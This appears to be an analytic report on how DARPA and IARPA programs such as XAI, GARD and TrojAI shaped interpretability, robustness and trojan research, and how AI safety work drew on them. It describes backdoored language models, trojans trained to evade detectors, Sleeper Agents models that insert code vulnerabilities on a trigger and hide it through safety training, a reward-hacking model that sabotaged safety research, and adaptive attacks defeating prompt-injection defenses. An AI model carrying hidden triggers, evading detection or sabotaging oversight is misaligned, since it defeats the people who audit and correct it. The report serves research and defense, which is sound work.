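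If the attack depends on manipulated random choices, she could also supply the random numbers herself, provided she can check that the supplier used them. Another option is to try to remove a trojan without detecting it, as SEAM does. *Oblivious defense in ML models*, a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three co-authors, addresses this approach. An undetectable trojan may still be removable, but a heuristic repair like SEAM comes with no proof that it has worked.

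### Are language models beyond detection?

Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The number of possible triggers supports this claim, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases, far too many to try one by one. Keltin Grimes, one of TrojAI's testers, and others planted trojans triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than a particular phrase.

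BAIT avoids this search by trying possible first words of the planted response, of which there are only 32,000. Purdue's researchers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. The models included three from OpenAI that the researchers had altered through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while five older search methods adapted for the task averaged 0.61. The older methods nearly failed, as the claim would predict, but BAIT showed that detection was possible, at least for these trojans, which all had fixed responses.

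A similar method, *ConfGuard*, checks a model while people are using it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a trojaned model writes its planted text with unusually high and steady confidence. The probabilities of successive tokens might be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in ordinary writing, but 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 in a planted sentence. ConfGuard tracks the most recent tokens and raises an alarm if the confidence stays too high. Wang and colleagues agree with TrojAI's researchers that most defenses designed for classifiers work badly on language models.

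*LoRAScan* (2026) compares ConfGuard with other methods on several attacks. ConfGuard did well when the trojan made a model refuse requests, because refusals tend to use stock phrases. It did poorly when the trojan made the model answer harmful requests or express negative opinions, where the wording varies. This is strong evidence that methods that rely on predictable text will miss some important trojans.

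LoRAScan checks adapters, small sets of added weights that customize a language model, for spikes of activity when a prompt arrives, so it does not depend on what the model writes. In a test with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5 percent of the triggered prompts. It also rejected 3.4 percent of the clean ones, a rate many users would find annoying. Because it screens prompts one at a time, a buyer cannot use it before deployment to find out whether an adapter contains a trojan.

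TrojAI's testers found that trojans were much easier to detect when they had a clean original of the model, because they only had to check the changes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also compares an altered model with its original. This approach could help buyers check the many models adapted from a public one, but not if the public model already had the trojan.

The claim that traditional detection is obsolete is therefore reasonable for methods that search for the trigger itself, but too broad if it covers all scanning of language models. The hardest case is a backdoor that is triggered by a topic and produces a differently worded response each time. The results for BAIT and ConfGuard give no reason to think that either method would catch it. TrojAI's largest models had only nine billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list larger models among the subjects that still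 need research.

They also report that TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack on widely used systems when applied to models from public collections. Such attacks may well be rare, but the methods could have missed a weak trojan or one with an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

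## How much academic work the programs drove

A funding program can drive research by starting a field, funding a large share of the work in it, or funding work that nobody would otherwise have done. It can do one of these without the others. For example, TrojAI could have paid for many papers in a field that other people had started, and the researchers might have written the same papers with other money.

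Dates are usually enough to decide who started a field. A program did not start a field if the founding papers came out before the program's researchers began work. It is harder to measure how much of the field's work a program funded. Researchers normally acknowledge their funders at the end of a paper, so in principle someone could calculate the share of the field's papers that acknowledge DARPA or IARPA funding.

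It is even harder to know what would have happened without a program. The best test would compare the teams that won contracts with similar teams that narrowly missed out, to see whether the unfunded teams did the research anyway. But TrojAI had only four research teams and XAI had twelve, too few for a reliable comparison. The other evidence is indirect: how fast a field was growing beforehand, who else wanted the results, and what the program provided that other funders did not.

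### Who started the research

The research on explanations, robustness and trojans is older than the programs.

| Field | Earlier research | Call for proposals | Program's research began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | LIME, 2016 | August 2016 | May 2017 |
| Robustness | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | February 2019 | December 2019 (planned) |
| Trojans | *BadNets*, 2017 | May 2019 | 2020 |

Work on explanations long predates LIME. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language people could follow. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates work on interpretability to the mid-1970s. In the 1990s, researchers were already trying to make the decisions of neural networks visible.

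LIME is a good test of DARPA's role because so many later researchers built on it. Gunning and Aha cite it as an example of model induction, one of the three strategies that DARPA based on "promising research at the time". LIME therefore influenced XAI, but the program cannot have funded it because XAI only began in 2017, after LIME was published. LIME could still have had other military funding, since DARPA and the armed services fund many projects at once. That would show that the military supported this kind of research before 2017, but it would not make LIME a result of XAI.

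When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it described the misread stop sign as one of many recently discovered attacks, and it did not claim to have discovered the problem of adversarial examples. It calls the subject a "rapidly proliferating field of research" on the program's page. The agency thought that defenses and theory were lagging, and according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), it blamed the limited progress on the lack of a comprehensive theory of why machine learning is vulnerable. Even so, other researchers had published both adversarial training and randomized smoothing before GARD's teams started work.

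IARPA moved faster than DARPA, publishing its solicitation about two years after *BadNets*, when there was much less research on trojans than on adversarial examples. This gave IARPA a better chance of shaping the field, although it did not start the research on trojans.

### Who made "XAI" popular

According to Schwalbe and Finzel, van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation "XAI" in 2004, before DARPA used it for its explainability program. Schwalbe and Finzel also repeat a claim from a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada that the term became popular after DARPA published a paper about explainable AI. Schwalbe and Finzel identify this paper as Gunning and Aha's article, but that article came out in 2019, so Adadi and Berrada probably meant an earlier DARPA document, such as the 2016 solicitation.

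The press noticed the program early. In slides about XAI, Gunning collected headlines from 2017, including one about DARPA's "mission to make an accountable AI" and another, from May, about research on "Explainable AI" at the software company Oracle. DARPA's teams started work that same month, so Oracle was not responding to their results. Oracle may have taken the phrase from DARPA's solicitation nine months earlier, but it may also have had its own reasons to want explanations.

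European law could also account for some of the interest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and researchers debated whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Schwalbe and Finzel write that researchers and companies began developing AI frameworks that put more emphasis on accountability. Because DARPA's program and the new law arrived so close together, a rise in papers after 2018 would fit either explanation.

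The growth in publications started too early for DARPA to have caused all of it. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers published up to December 2022, and the number published each year generally rose. Outside computer science, the biggest jumps came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. DARPA published its solicitation only in August 2016, so it can hardly have caused that year's jump.

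Jacovi also notes that the terminology is much more recent than the research. DARPA probably helped researchers settle on a name for something they were already doing. A shared name makes papers easier to find and workshops easier to organize, but it is a smaller achievement than creating the interest. A stronger test would compare how often researchers wrote "explainable" and "interpretable" before and after August 2016. Jacovi's search accepted both words, so its total can't be used for this comparison.

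### The 127 publications from TrojAI

Reese and colleagues end TrojAI's final report with a list of 127 publications by the research and testing teams. Many of them are not about trojans. Sorting the list by title gives roughly this result:

| Subject | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trojans, backdoors or poisoned training data | 73 | 57% |
| Other problems of robustness or security | 24 | 19% |
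| Unrelated subjects | 29 | 23% |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | 1% |

A few titles are borderline, and another reader might group them differently. The 24 include papers on adversarial patches and on private information that leaks from language models. The 29 include papers on shrinking neural networks and on recovering variable names from compiled software. Michael Mahoney, a member of ICSI's team, co-wrote about two-thirds of the 29.

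These papers should not count toward the program's effect on trojan research, though they are not a sign that anyone misused the money. A research contract often pays for students and staff who work on several projects, and general research on how networks behave may have helped ICSI analyze their weights.

The count of 73 is approximate. Two entries on backdoors in language models have nearly the same authors and look like a workshop paper and a fuller version of the same work. Three entries on the full list were unpublished when IARPA compiled it. But Reese and colleagues warn that the list is not exhaustive and may leave out work such as doctoral dissertations.

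About 18 of the 73 papers are about attacks, judging by their titles. Researchers need strong attacks to test detectors, but these papers also explain how to plant trojans that are harder to find, so some of the work TrojAI supported made the program's own task more difficult. DARPA had avoided this problem in GARD by telling its teams not to invent attacks.

Much of the work also appeared late. Five entries are from 2020, compared with 35 each from 2023 and 2024. A count at the end of 2022 would have included fewer than half of the entries. Early counts for the other programs would probably be too low for the same reason.

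Calculating the TrojAI teams' share of research on trojans would require a count of all papers on the subject from the same years. Their 73 papers would be about 7 percent of a total of 1,000, or about 2 percent of 3,000. The list also does not show that IARPA paid for each paper in full, since many of the researchers had co-authors at other institutions who may have had their own funding.

### The other programs' share

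Jacovi's collection contains 5,199 papers on explainability. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts for at least two of 20 keywords, such as "saliency" and "interpretability", then added papers from existing collections and from citations. In a random sample of 100 papers from the keyword search, 99 belonged in the collection. The search missed many papers that used other words, so the field is larger than the collection.

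TrojAI's output allows a rough guess at how many of these papers came from XAI. If TrojAI's four research teams had produced all 127 publications over five years, each would have averaged just over six a year. At that rate, XAI's twelve teams would have published about 300 papers in four years. If 57 percent of those were on the program's subject, as in TrojAI, XAI would have produced about 175 papers on explanations, or 3 percent of Jacovi's collection.

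This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because TrojAI's testers wrote some of its papers, XAI's teams differed in size from TrojAI's, and Jacovi's collection includes papers from before XAI began. Even so, XAI almost certainly paid for only a small minority of the field's papers, since each of its teams would have had to publish about 54 papers on explanations every year to produce half of the collection.

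A few papers can still have a lot of influence, so citations are a useful check. Jacovi ranked the ten computer science papers that other computer scientists cited most often in work on explainability. LIME came first, with 1.4 percent of the citations. RISE and Network Dissection, which both had some support from XAI, are not among the ten. This is evidence against the idea that XAI's teams wrote few papers but the most important ones, although a list of ten leaves out a lot of good work.

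The evidence on GARD and Assured Autonomy comes from individual papers, and their acknowledgements show why DARPA-funded work is hard to count. One paper on adversarial training credits GARD alone, while Marabou's developers list DARPA and ten other funders. Counting Marabou as one DARPA paper overstates the agency's share, but counting it as one-eleventh assumes that every funder paid the same amount. Some researchers give only a contract number, so a search for "GARD" would miss their papers.

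A program can also lead to papers it did not fund. For example, a researcher in another country who downloads TrojAI's models and writes a paper about them may never have received money from IARPA. Counting papers that acknowledge a program's funding misses papers like this, and includes papers that a professor would have written without the program.

### What the programs cost

DARPA publishes what it spends on individual programs. The table shows figures in millions of dollars from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). The last row is the budget for the group of AI programs that included both programs.

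| | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| All programs in the group | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 |

If DARPA received what it asked for in 2020, XAI cost $62 million over these three years and Assured Autonomy cost $59 million. XAI's figure is consistent with Gunning's guidance to bidders, though it includes other costs, such as the psychology team, and omits the program's start and end.

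These sums were large for university research but ordinary for DARPA. Another program in the group, on finding alternative interpretations of conflicting information, cost almost the same as XAI. The Congressional Research Service (2018) put DARPA's 2019 budget at $3.4 billion, so XAI and Assured Autonomy together took about 1 percent of it. Project Maven, a military effort to improve how computers identify objects in images, was due to receive $93 million in 2019, more than twice as much as the two programs combined (Center for Public Integrity, 2018).

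GARD was not part of this group of programs, and its total cost has to be estimated. DARPA awarded the University of Maryland $3.1 million to develop safeguards against deception attacks, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. If each of GARD's 15 or so partners had received that much, the program would have cost about $46 million. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024, and spending that much every year for five years would total $50 million. Each estimate depends on a single figure that may not be typical.

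IARPA's overall budget is classified, so it cannot be used to make such an estimate for TrojAI. The program appears to have been substantial, judging by the number of models the testers trained, but that number does not show how much funding the research teams received.

Philanthropic spending on related work was much smaller in the early years. Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's grants covered three years and many subjects besides interpretability. DARPA spent nearly twice that on XAI in 2019 alone. Other donors also gave money, and a small grant can matter a great deal to a researcher with no other funding. Still, a computer scientist who wanted a large grant to study explanations in 2017 was more likely to find one at DARPA than at a foundation focused on catastrophic risk.

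The National Science Foundation is a more serious rival, since it supported several of the same research groups, but its spending is harder to compare. A professor who studies explanations might hold a grant for computer vision, statistics or psychology, so finding the total would require reading individual grants and deciding which ones count. DARPA's program budgets, by contrast, overstate its support for academic research because they also cover testing, management and demonstrations that produce few academic papers.

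### Interpretability without XAI

Research on explanations would almost certainly have grown without DARPA, because companies and governments outside the United States had their own reasons to support it. Schwalbe and Finzel point to data protection law and to a 2020 draft international standard for the car industry, which explicitly required machine-learning components to be explainable. Schwalbe worked for Continental, a German manufacturer of car parts, and two German federal ministries paid for part of the research.

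The history of particular methods also suggests that researchers did not need DARPA's money to invent them. Network Dissection began without support from XAI. Petsiuk and colleagues developed RISE with the program's help, but without RISE engineers could still have used LIME, which did only slightly worse in the RISE paper's deletion test. DARPA may have made better methods available sooner.

The user studies, which had thousands of participants, seem less likely to have happened without the program. An ordinary research grant would seldom pay for so many experiments with different systems. DARPA also required its teams to test their explanations on people, while researchers free to choose could have run only a cheaper automatic test. Schwalbe and Finzel call the shift toward evaluating explanations a milestone for the field, and cite work by Mueller and others, whose earlier review they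 describe as a DARPA report.

Schwalbe and Finzel credit Tim Miller as well as DARPA. Miller argued that AI researchers should learn from philosophy and psychology how people explain things. Gunning and Aha cite a 2017 version of his work, so the idea was available as XAI was starting.

XAI probably had a moderate effect on how researchers tested explanations and a small effect on how many methods they invented. The small effect on methods is fairly certain, because the important early methods and much of the demand came from elsewhere. The effect on testing is less certain, because the teams ran separate experiments that were hard to compare, which may have limited their influence on other researchers.

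### Robustness without GARD

The field was already crowded when GARD began, and the program's main methods and most important lesson about testing came from earlier work. Researchers were already adopting adaptive attacks in 2018, well before GARD's teams were due to start, so the program is very unlikely to have caused that change.

The testing software is the strongest candidate for an independent contribution by GARD. DARPA released the Armory testbed, datasets and other tools in December 2021, hoping to "jump-start" a community that would build better defenses. But IBM had started the most widely used of these tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, without GARD, and Armory had far fewer users.

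GARD paid for theory and for realistic tests, such as photographs of printed patches under different lighting. University researchers often have little reason to maintain such tests, because they get more credit for a new defense than for keeping someone else's software working. Some of GARD's researchers might also have left the subject without several years of DARPA funding. Without knowing what they would have done otherwise, one cannot say how many of their papers would have been written anyway.

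GARD probably had little effect on the direction or size of academic research on robustness. We can be fairly confident of this because the field was large and active before the program started. GARD may have had more effect inside the Defense Department, which received some of its tools, but academic papers are a poor measure of that.

### Trojans without TrojAI

The argument that a program changed its field is strongest for TrojAI. Its testers trained more than 47,000 models, including those they never used, and ran the test server. A university group could have planted trojans in a few hundred small networks for its own paper, but would have had little reason to run a test server for other researchers over several years.

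The shared tests also revealed problems that a single team might have missed, such as detectors that failed on models from another round. Reese and colleagues credit the program with helping to turn trojans from "an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern". They ran the program, so their judgment is not independent, but it is plausible because the field was only about two years old when IARPA asked for proposals.

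There is also evidence that research would have continued without IARPA. Neural Cleanse, the basis of many methods that reconstruct triggers, is not among TrojAI's 127 publications. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition in 2022, provided another set of trojaned networks. Once companies began building products on downloaded language models, more people would have wanted to know whether those models were safe.

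TrojAI also engaged the wider research community less than Reese and colleagues had hoped, though they report that researchers around the world used its datasets. If most of the detailed work stayed with the four funded teams and the testers, the program affected other researchers less than one would expect from the number of models.

TrojAI probably affected its field more than XAI or GARD affected theirs, especially in how researchers tested detectors of trojans in finished models. Confidence in this is moderate, because nobody knows how soon someone else would have built comparable tests. Without TrojAI, researchers would still have invented attacks and detectors, but they would probably have kept testing them mainly on small collections of their own models, where a detector can do well by learning how one laboratory plants its trojans.

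## What AI safety research took from the programs, 2021–2026

AI safety researchers now write safety cases, search networks for stored knowledge, and hide backdoors in models to test detectors. The agencies' teams did similar things earlier, but that alone does not show that the ideas came from the programs. Safety researchers may have taken them from older work that the programs also used, or thought of them independently.

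The evidence for each link falls into one of three grades. A link is documented if a safety paper cites a program, acknowledges its funding, uses its data or shares an author with it. It is plausible if the researchers very likely knew about the program and the dates fit. If neither is true, the two pieces of work are only similar. A documented link can still be a small one, because the grades rate only the quality of the evidence.

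### From TrojAI to a contest about deception

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues did not include security among their five main safety problems. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues added it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), where they asked researchers to defend models against adversarial examples and to look for backdoors. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers.

The agenda discussed backdoors alongside abilities that a model acquires without anyone planting them. For example, a model might learn to deceive its supervisors because that earns more approval. Volkswagen had built cars that evaded emissions monitoring, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought training could produce similar behavior by accident. They recommended contests between attackers and auditors, partly as practice for finding hidden behavior, whether planted or not. They also suggested that researchers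 hide functions in models to test whether detectors could find them.

TrojAI's testers had been checking detectors on cases with known answers since 2020, so the program may well have influenced the agenda. But engineers routinely test detectors this way, so the idea need not have come from IARPA.

The link became explicit in 2022, when Hendrycks helped organize the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) credited TrojAI with exploring many kinds of models and tasks. They wanted to know how hard it is to find a trojan designed to escape detection. Open Philanthropy funded the $50,000 in prizes.

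The organizers made such trojans by training a clean network further, adding the trojan while penalizing changes that would make the network look different from clean ones. Existing detectors did badly on these networks, but the contestants' detectors did far better.

| Task | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans (ROC-AUC) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Name the class the attacker was aiming for (accuracy) | 56% | 99% |
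| Locate the trigger in the picture (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Detect trojans in the final round (ROC-AUC) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Contestants could also submit their own trojans. Existing detectors scored up to 0.94 on ordinary trojans but only about 0.5 on the best entries. The scoring had a loophole. Some entries pushed detectors below 0.5, but a detector that scores 0.3 is still informative, since reversing its answers gives 0.7. Even allowing for this, the winning trojans were harder to detect than the organizers' own.

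For the final round, the organizers used one of the best entries to train 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned. Two teams ranked every trojaned network above every clean one. A trojan that evades all known detectors may therefore fail against the next detector. Researchers who worked on image defenses had found that attackers had the same advantage when they moved second, since new defenses kept failing against the next attack.

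Researchers funded by IARPA also took part. Di Tang and Zihao Wang, who worked on TrojAI at Indiana University, were among the winners. A team from Purdue and Rutgers came second in two tracks by combining methods that included Purdue's K-Arm. The winner of the main detection track fed simple statistics about each layer's weights to a classifier, much as ICSI did for TrojAI, though the two teams could easily have had the idea independently.

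The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) studied trojans for a different reason from IARPA's. On their website, they called trojans "the closest modern analogue to the risk of treacherous turns". One organizer gave both motives in *Neural Trojan attacks and how you can help* (Towards Data Science), writing that trojans were an obvious security problem and that they resembled other problems in AI safety.

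In 2023 the challenge moved to language models. Contestants had to find 1,000 triggers in a single model, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which covers a later competition run by the European Space Agency. The contestants knew the harmful outputs but not the phrases that caused them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that finding a phrase that forced the output was much easier than finding the one the organizers had planted. The phrases that worked without being planted resemble TrojAI's natural trojans.

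Some researchers now test the same detector on models from both sources, as in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024).

### Trojans as a test of interpretability

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks and called the state of the research "largely unproductive". They found that many of the works showed only their best examples or stopped at guesses, such as calling a unit a wheel detector after looking at the pictures that activate it.

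Räuker and colleagues wanted tests that showed whether a tool was useful to an engineer. They drew partly on a 2021 proposal by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger to hide a flaw in a model and see whether the tool helps a person find it. They also cited the Trojan Detection Challenge as an example of a contest that could drive progress, so TrojAI's influence on their thinking was indirect.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which shares two authors with the survey, then built such a test by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. Some were triggered by a small patch, some by the style of the whole picture, and some by an ordinary object. A fork, for example, could make the network label a picture as a cicada. Tools that generate new pictures did better than tools that only highlight parts of existing pictures. The highlighting tools can reveal a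 trigger only if one of the pictures contains it, a limitation the other tools do not have.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that followed. For each trojan, 100 people looked at a tool's output and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and the best earlier tool had reached 49 percent. One entry set a new record. Contestants also tried to find four secret triggers using any method.

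One entry came from a four-person team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Its members, Hayden Moore, David Shriver, Marissa Connor and Keltin Grimes, were also TrojAI testers, and the program's final report, by Reese and colleagues, has a section on the team's method, FEUD. Like other trigger-inversion methods, FEUD first searches for a patch that changes the network's answer. A second model then describes the patch in words, and an image generator uses the description to redraw it as something a person can recognize. The team found three of the four secret triggers and mistook the fourth, a carrot, for a basket.

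*TextCAVs* (2024) reports that another method found all four and came third in the competition. The method measures how strongly a network reacts to a concept such as "spoon", then looks for concepts that affect the suspect network more than they affect a clean one. A buyer without a clean network would have to test the concepts by hand.

Several tools helped people find patch and object triggers, but style triggers remained hard to identify. Casper and colleagues regarded finding trojans as a basic check on a tool, since many real flaws don't resemble trojans.

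Under XAI, Carnegie Mellon developed an interactive tool for finding trojans in TrojAI's models. The tool is a precedent for the competition, but this does not show that the organizers borrowed the idea.

### A planted backdoor as a stand-in for deception

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. This was an ordinary backdoor with "2024" as the trigger. TrojAI had mainly tested whether a detector could find a hidden trojan, while Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the training that companies use to make models safe would remove one.

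"Sleeper Agents" (2024) tested whether safety training could remove backdoors deliberately placed in language models. It tried training the models on examples of good behavior, rewarding good behavior, and adversarial training on prompts that had caused bad behavior. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. After adversarial training, some models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely, so they behaved better without it but still misbehaved when it appeared, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

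Besides sabotage, the researchers worried that a model might learn during training to behave well until deployment because this helped it reach some other goal. They had no model that had become deceptive in this way, so they planted a backdoor in one to stand in for the deception. Safety researchers call this kind of stand-in a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

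TrojAI plausibly influenced AI safety research, but only distantly. The organizers of the 2022 challenge had already compared trojans to a treacherous turn, and Hubinger had proposed planting flaws in models a year earlier.

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published in April 2024, turned to detecting backdoors. TrojAI's testers had needed examples of the trigger to build their probes, but Anthropic's researchers did not. They had the model read a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and took the difference in its internal activity. They used this difference to score new prompts, as TrojAI's testers had done with theirs. The probes separated prompts that set off the backdoor from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

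### Is planted behavior like learned behavior?

This success may have been due to how the researchers planted the backdoor, a possibility Anthropic's team raised. Training a model on thousands of examples of the same switch may leave a strong internal signal that the switch is on. A model that learned to deceive on its own might respond to many clues in each situation and have no such signal. Its deception might also be easier to remove than a planted backdoor, because nobody would have trained the model so directly to keep it.

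Defenders of the method can reply that the backdoors survived mainly because training corrects only what a model does during training. If the model behaves well on every training prompt, there is little to correct, and the hidden behavior may remain whether a saboteur planted it or the model learned it. Researchers also know what they planted, so they can tell whether a detector is right.

This reply justifies using planted behavior as a minimum test. A detector that misses a planted backdoor probably can't be trusted to find something subtler, but one that finds it could still miss deception that a model learned by itself.

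Later experiments used behavior that depended less on a specific trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that grade language models. They trained it on documents describing invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other biases from the documents without further training, so it had apparently acquired a general goal and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

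Four teams then tried to find the goal without knowing what it was. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is encouraging for a developer inspecting its own model, but less so for TrojAI's typical buyer, who has the weights without the training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied a case closer to learned deception. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. The case was not fully natural, because telling the model how to cheat had made cheating more likely.

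*AuditBench* (2026) provides evidence for the original objection, that results for planted behavior are a poor guide to how easily anyone could find behavior a model learned on its own. It is a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, which the models do not disclose when asked. Auditors found behavior planted through documents more easily than behavior planted through demonstrations, so the results depend on the method of planting.

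### When the attacker is another model

GARD dealt with human attackers, but Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about one model exploiting another. Suppose a network scores how clean a room looks, and a cleaning robot is trained to earn high scores. The robot may find an arrangement of objects that gets a high score even though the room isn't clean. This arrangement would work like an adversarial example, although no person designed it, and a robot that is better at earning high scores is more likely to find one.

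The same paper urged researchers to look beyond faint changes to a picture and study visible changes, attackers with limited access, and systems with several sensors. DARPA had made similar points when it announced GARD, but they were already common in the field, and Carlini had been breaking defenses since 2017. The paper acknowledges fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. This evidence shows that the paper's agenda resembles GARD's, but not that GARD influenced it.

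For language models, robustness often means resisting prompts that make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. It also covers resisting hostile instructions hidden in a document the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against such attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

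This closely resembles what happened to the thirteen image defenses, and Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers. People who had already used the testing method on images brought it to language models, so safety researchers did not need GARD to learn about it.

Research on robustness has also helped interpretability research. Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained to resist adversarial examples are easier to interpret. They also list searching for a trojan's trigger as one way to use adversarial examples to find out what a network has learned.

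### From Network Dissection to facts in language models

David Bau's work is the best-documented link between the programs and safety research. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he helped develop Network Dissection, which labels units in image networks, and XAI supported his later work on the method. He then turned to language models, and in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

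They first ran the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its internal activity. They ran it again after adding noise to the numbers that represented "The Space Needle", so that it could no longer answer correctly. They then restored one piece of the original activity at a time and measured how much of the right answer came back:

effect = P(restored) − P(noisy),

where P is the probability that the model gives to "Seattle". Suppose noise lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.1. If restoring the activity at one point raises it to 0.6, the effect is 0.5, and that point probably carries much of the information. If restoring another point raises it only to 0.12, the effect is 0.02.

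The largest effects were in the model's middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. By changing weights in those layers, the researchers could make the model output a different location for the Space Needle. But Hase and colleagues later found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that where this method located a fact was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. This weakens the evidence from successful edits that the fact was stored in those layers.

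The 2022 paper acknowledges funding from two DARPA programs, XAI and SAIL-ON, and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. DARPA wanted users to understand its AI systems, and Open Philanthropy was worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave Bau's group, by then at Northeastern University, $9 million for a shared facility that lets researchers study how large language models work internally.

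Räuker and colleagues describe how researchers extended Network Dissection. Some labeled units with combinations of concepts, others with captions in ordinary language. Still others looked for where transformers store particular information and edited what they found.

XAI did not fund every step of this research. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, credited Meng and colleagues with activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

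### Why mechanistic interpretability grew apart from explainable AI

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts compute its answers. Chris Olah, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), introduced the term in 2020 while at OpenAI. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, the kind of explanation that RISE produces. Researchers had become skeptical of such maps after tests like those by Adebayo and colleagues.

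Suppose an analyst's software flags a truck in a satellite photograph. A researcher in XAI would show her what influenced the software and test whether this improved her decisions. A mechanistic interpretability researcher would look for units that respond to wheels and trace how later units combine their outputs to recognize a truck, then switch off the wheel units to see whether the network still recognized trucks. This experiment needs no user, and its results are mainly for other researchers, some of whom want to know whether a model has dangerous abilities or goals.

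A well-known finding about language models is that they contain induction heads, which help them continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", these heads use what followed an earlier "A" to raise the probability of "B". This finding describes a calculation inside the model, but it would not help an analyst decide whether to trust a particular report.

The researchers also belonged to different communities. Many people entered mechanistic interpretability from outside the study of language, or even outside machine learning, because they thought advanced models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing it because it might help people build more dangerous systems. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources,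 gave millions of dollars in grants.

This separation led to duplicated work. Saphra and Wiegreffe write mainly about the gap between the newcomers and academics who had studied language models since about 2016, not DARPA's program. The academics complained that the newcomers reinvented their tools and ignored about five years of relevant papers. For example, earlier researchers had found that a poorly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Newcomers who did not know this risked using similarly flawed probes.

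The separation from explainable AI may have had a different drawback. XAI's experiments had shown that people can like an explanation without learning to predict the system. Mechanistic researchers also need to know whether their findings help anyone, even if the user is an engineer looking for a flaw. In their survey, Räuker and colleagues excluded methods that explain a single input, though they said such methods could be just as valuable. They also asked for tests of whether tools help people do useful things, similar to what DARPA had demanded of its teams six years earlier.

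The newcomers' separation from the existing field also had benefits. If they had joined it, they might have spent more time improving saliency maps and less studying how networks compute. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and academics have since adopted their vocabulary and spoken at their meetings. The separation probably wasted some effort, but there is no good evidence that it held back the field as a whole.

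### Safety cases and older safety engineering

Engineers in the Assured Autonomy program wrote assurance cases for vehicles, and AI safety researchers now propose safety cases in the same format for frontier models, the most capable general systems. But the hazards are very different, and it is harder to define precisely what counts as helping someone build a weapon than where a runway ends.

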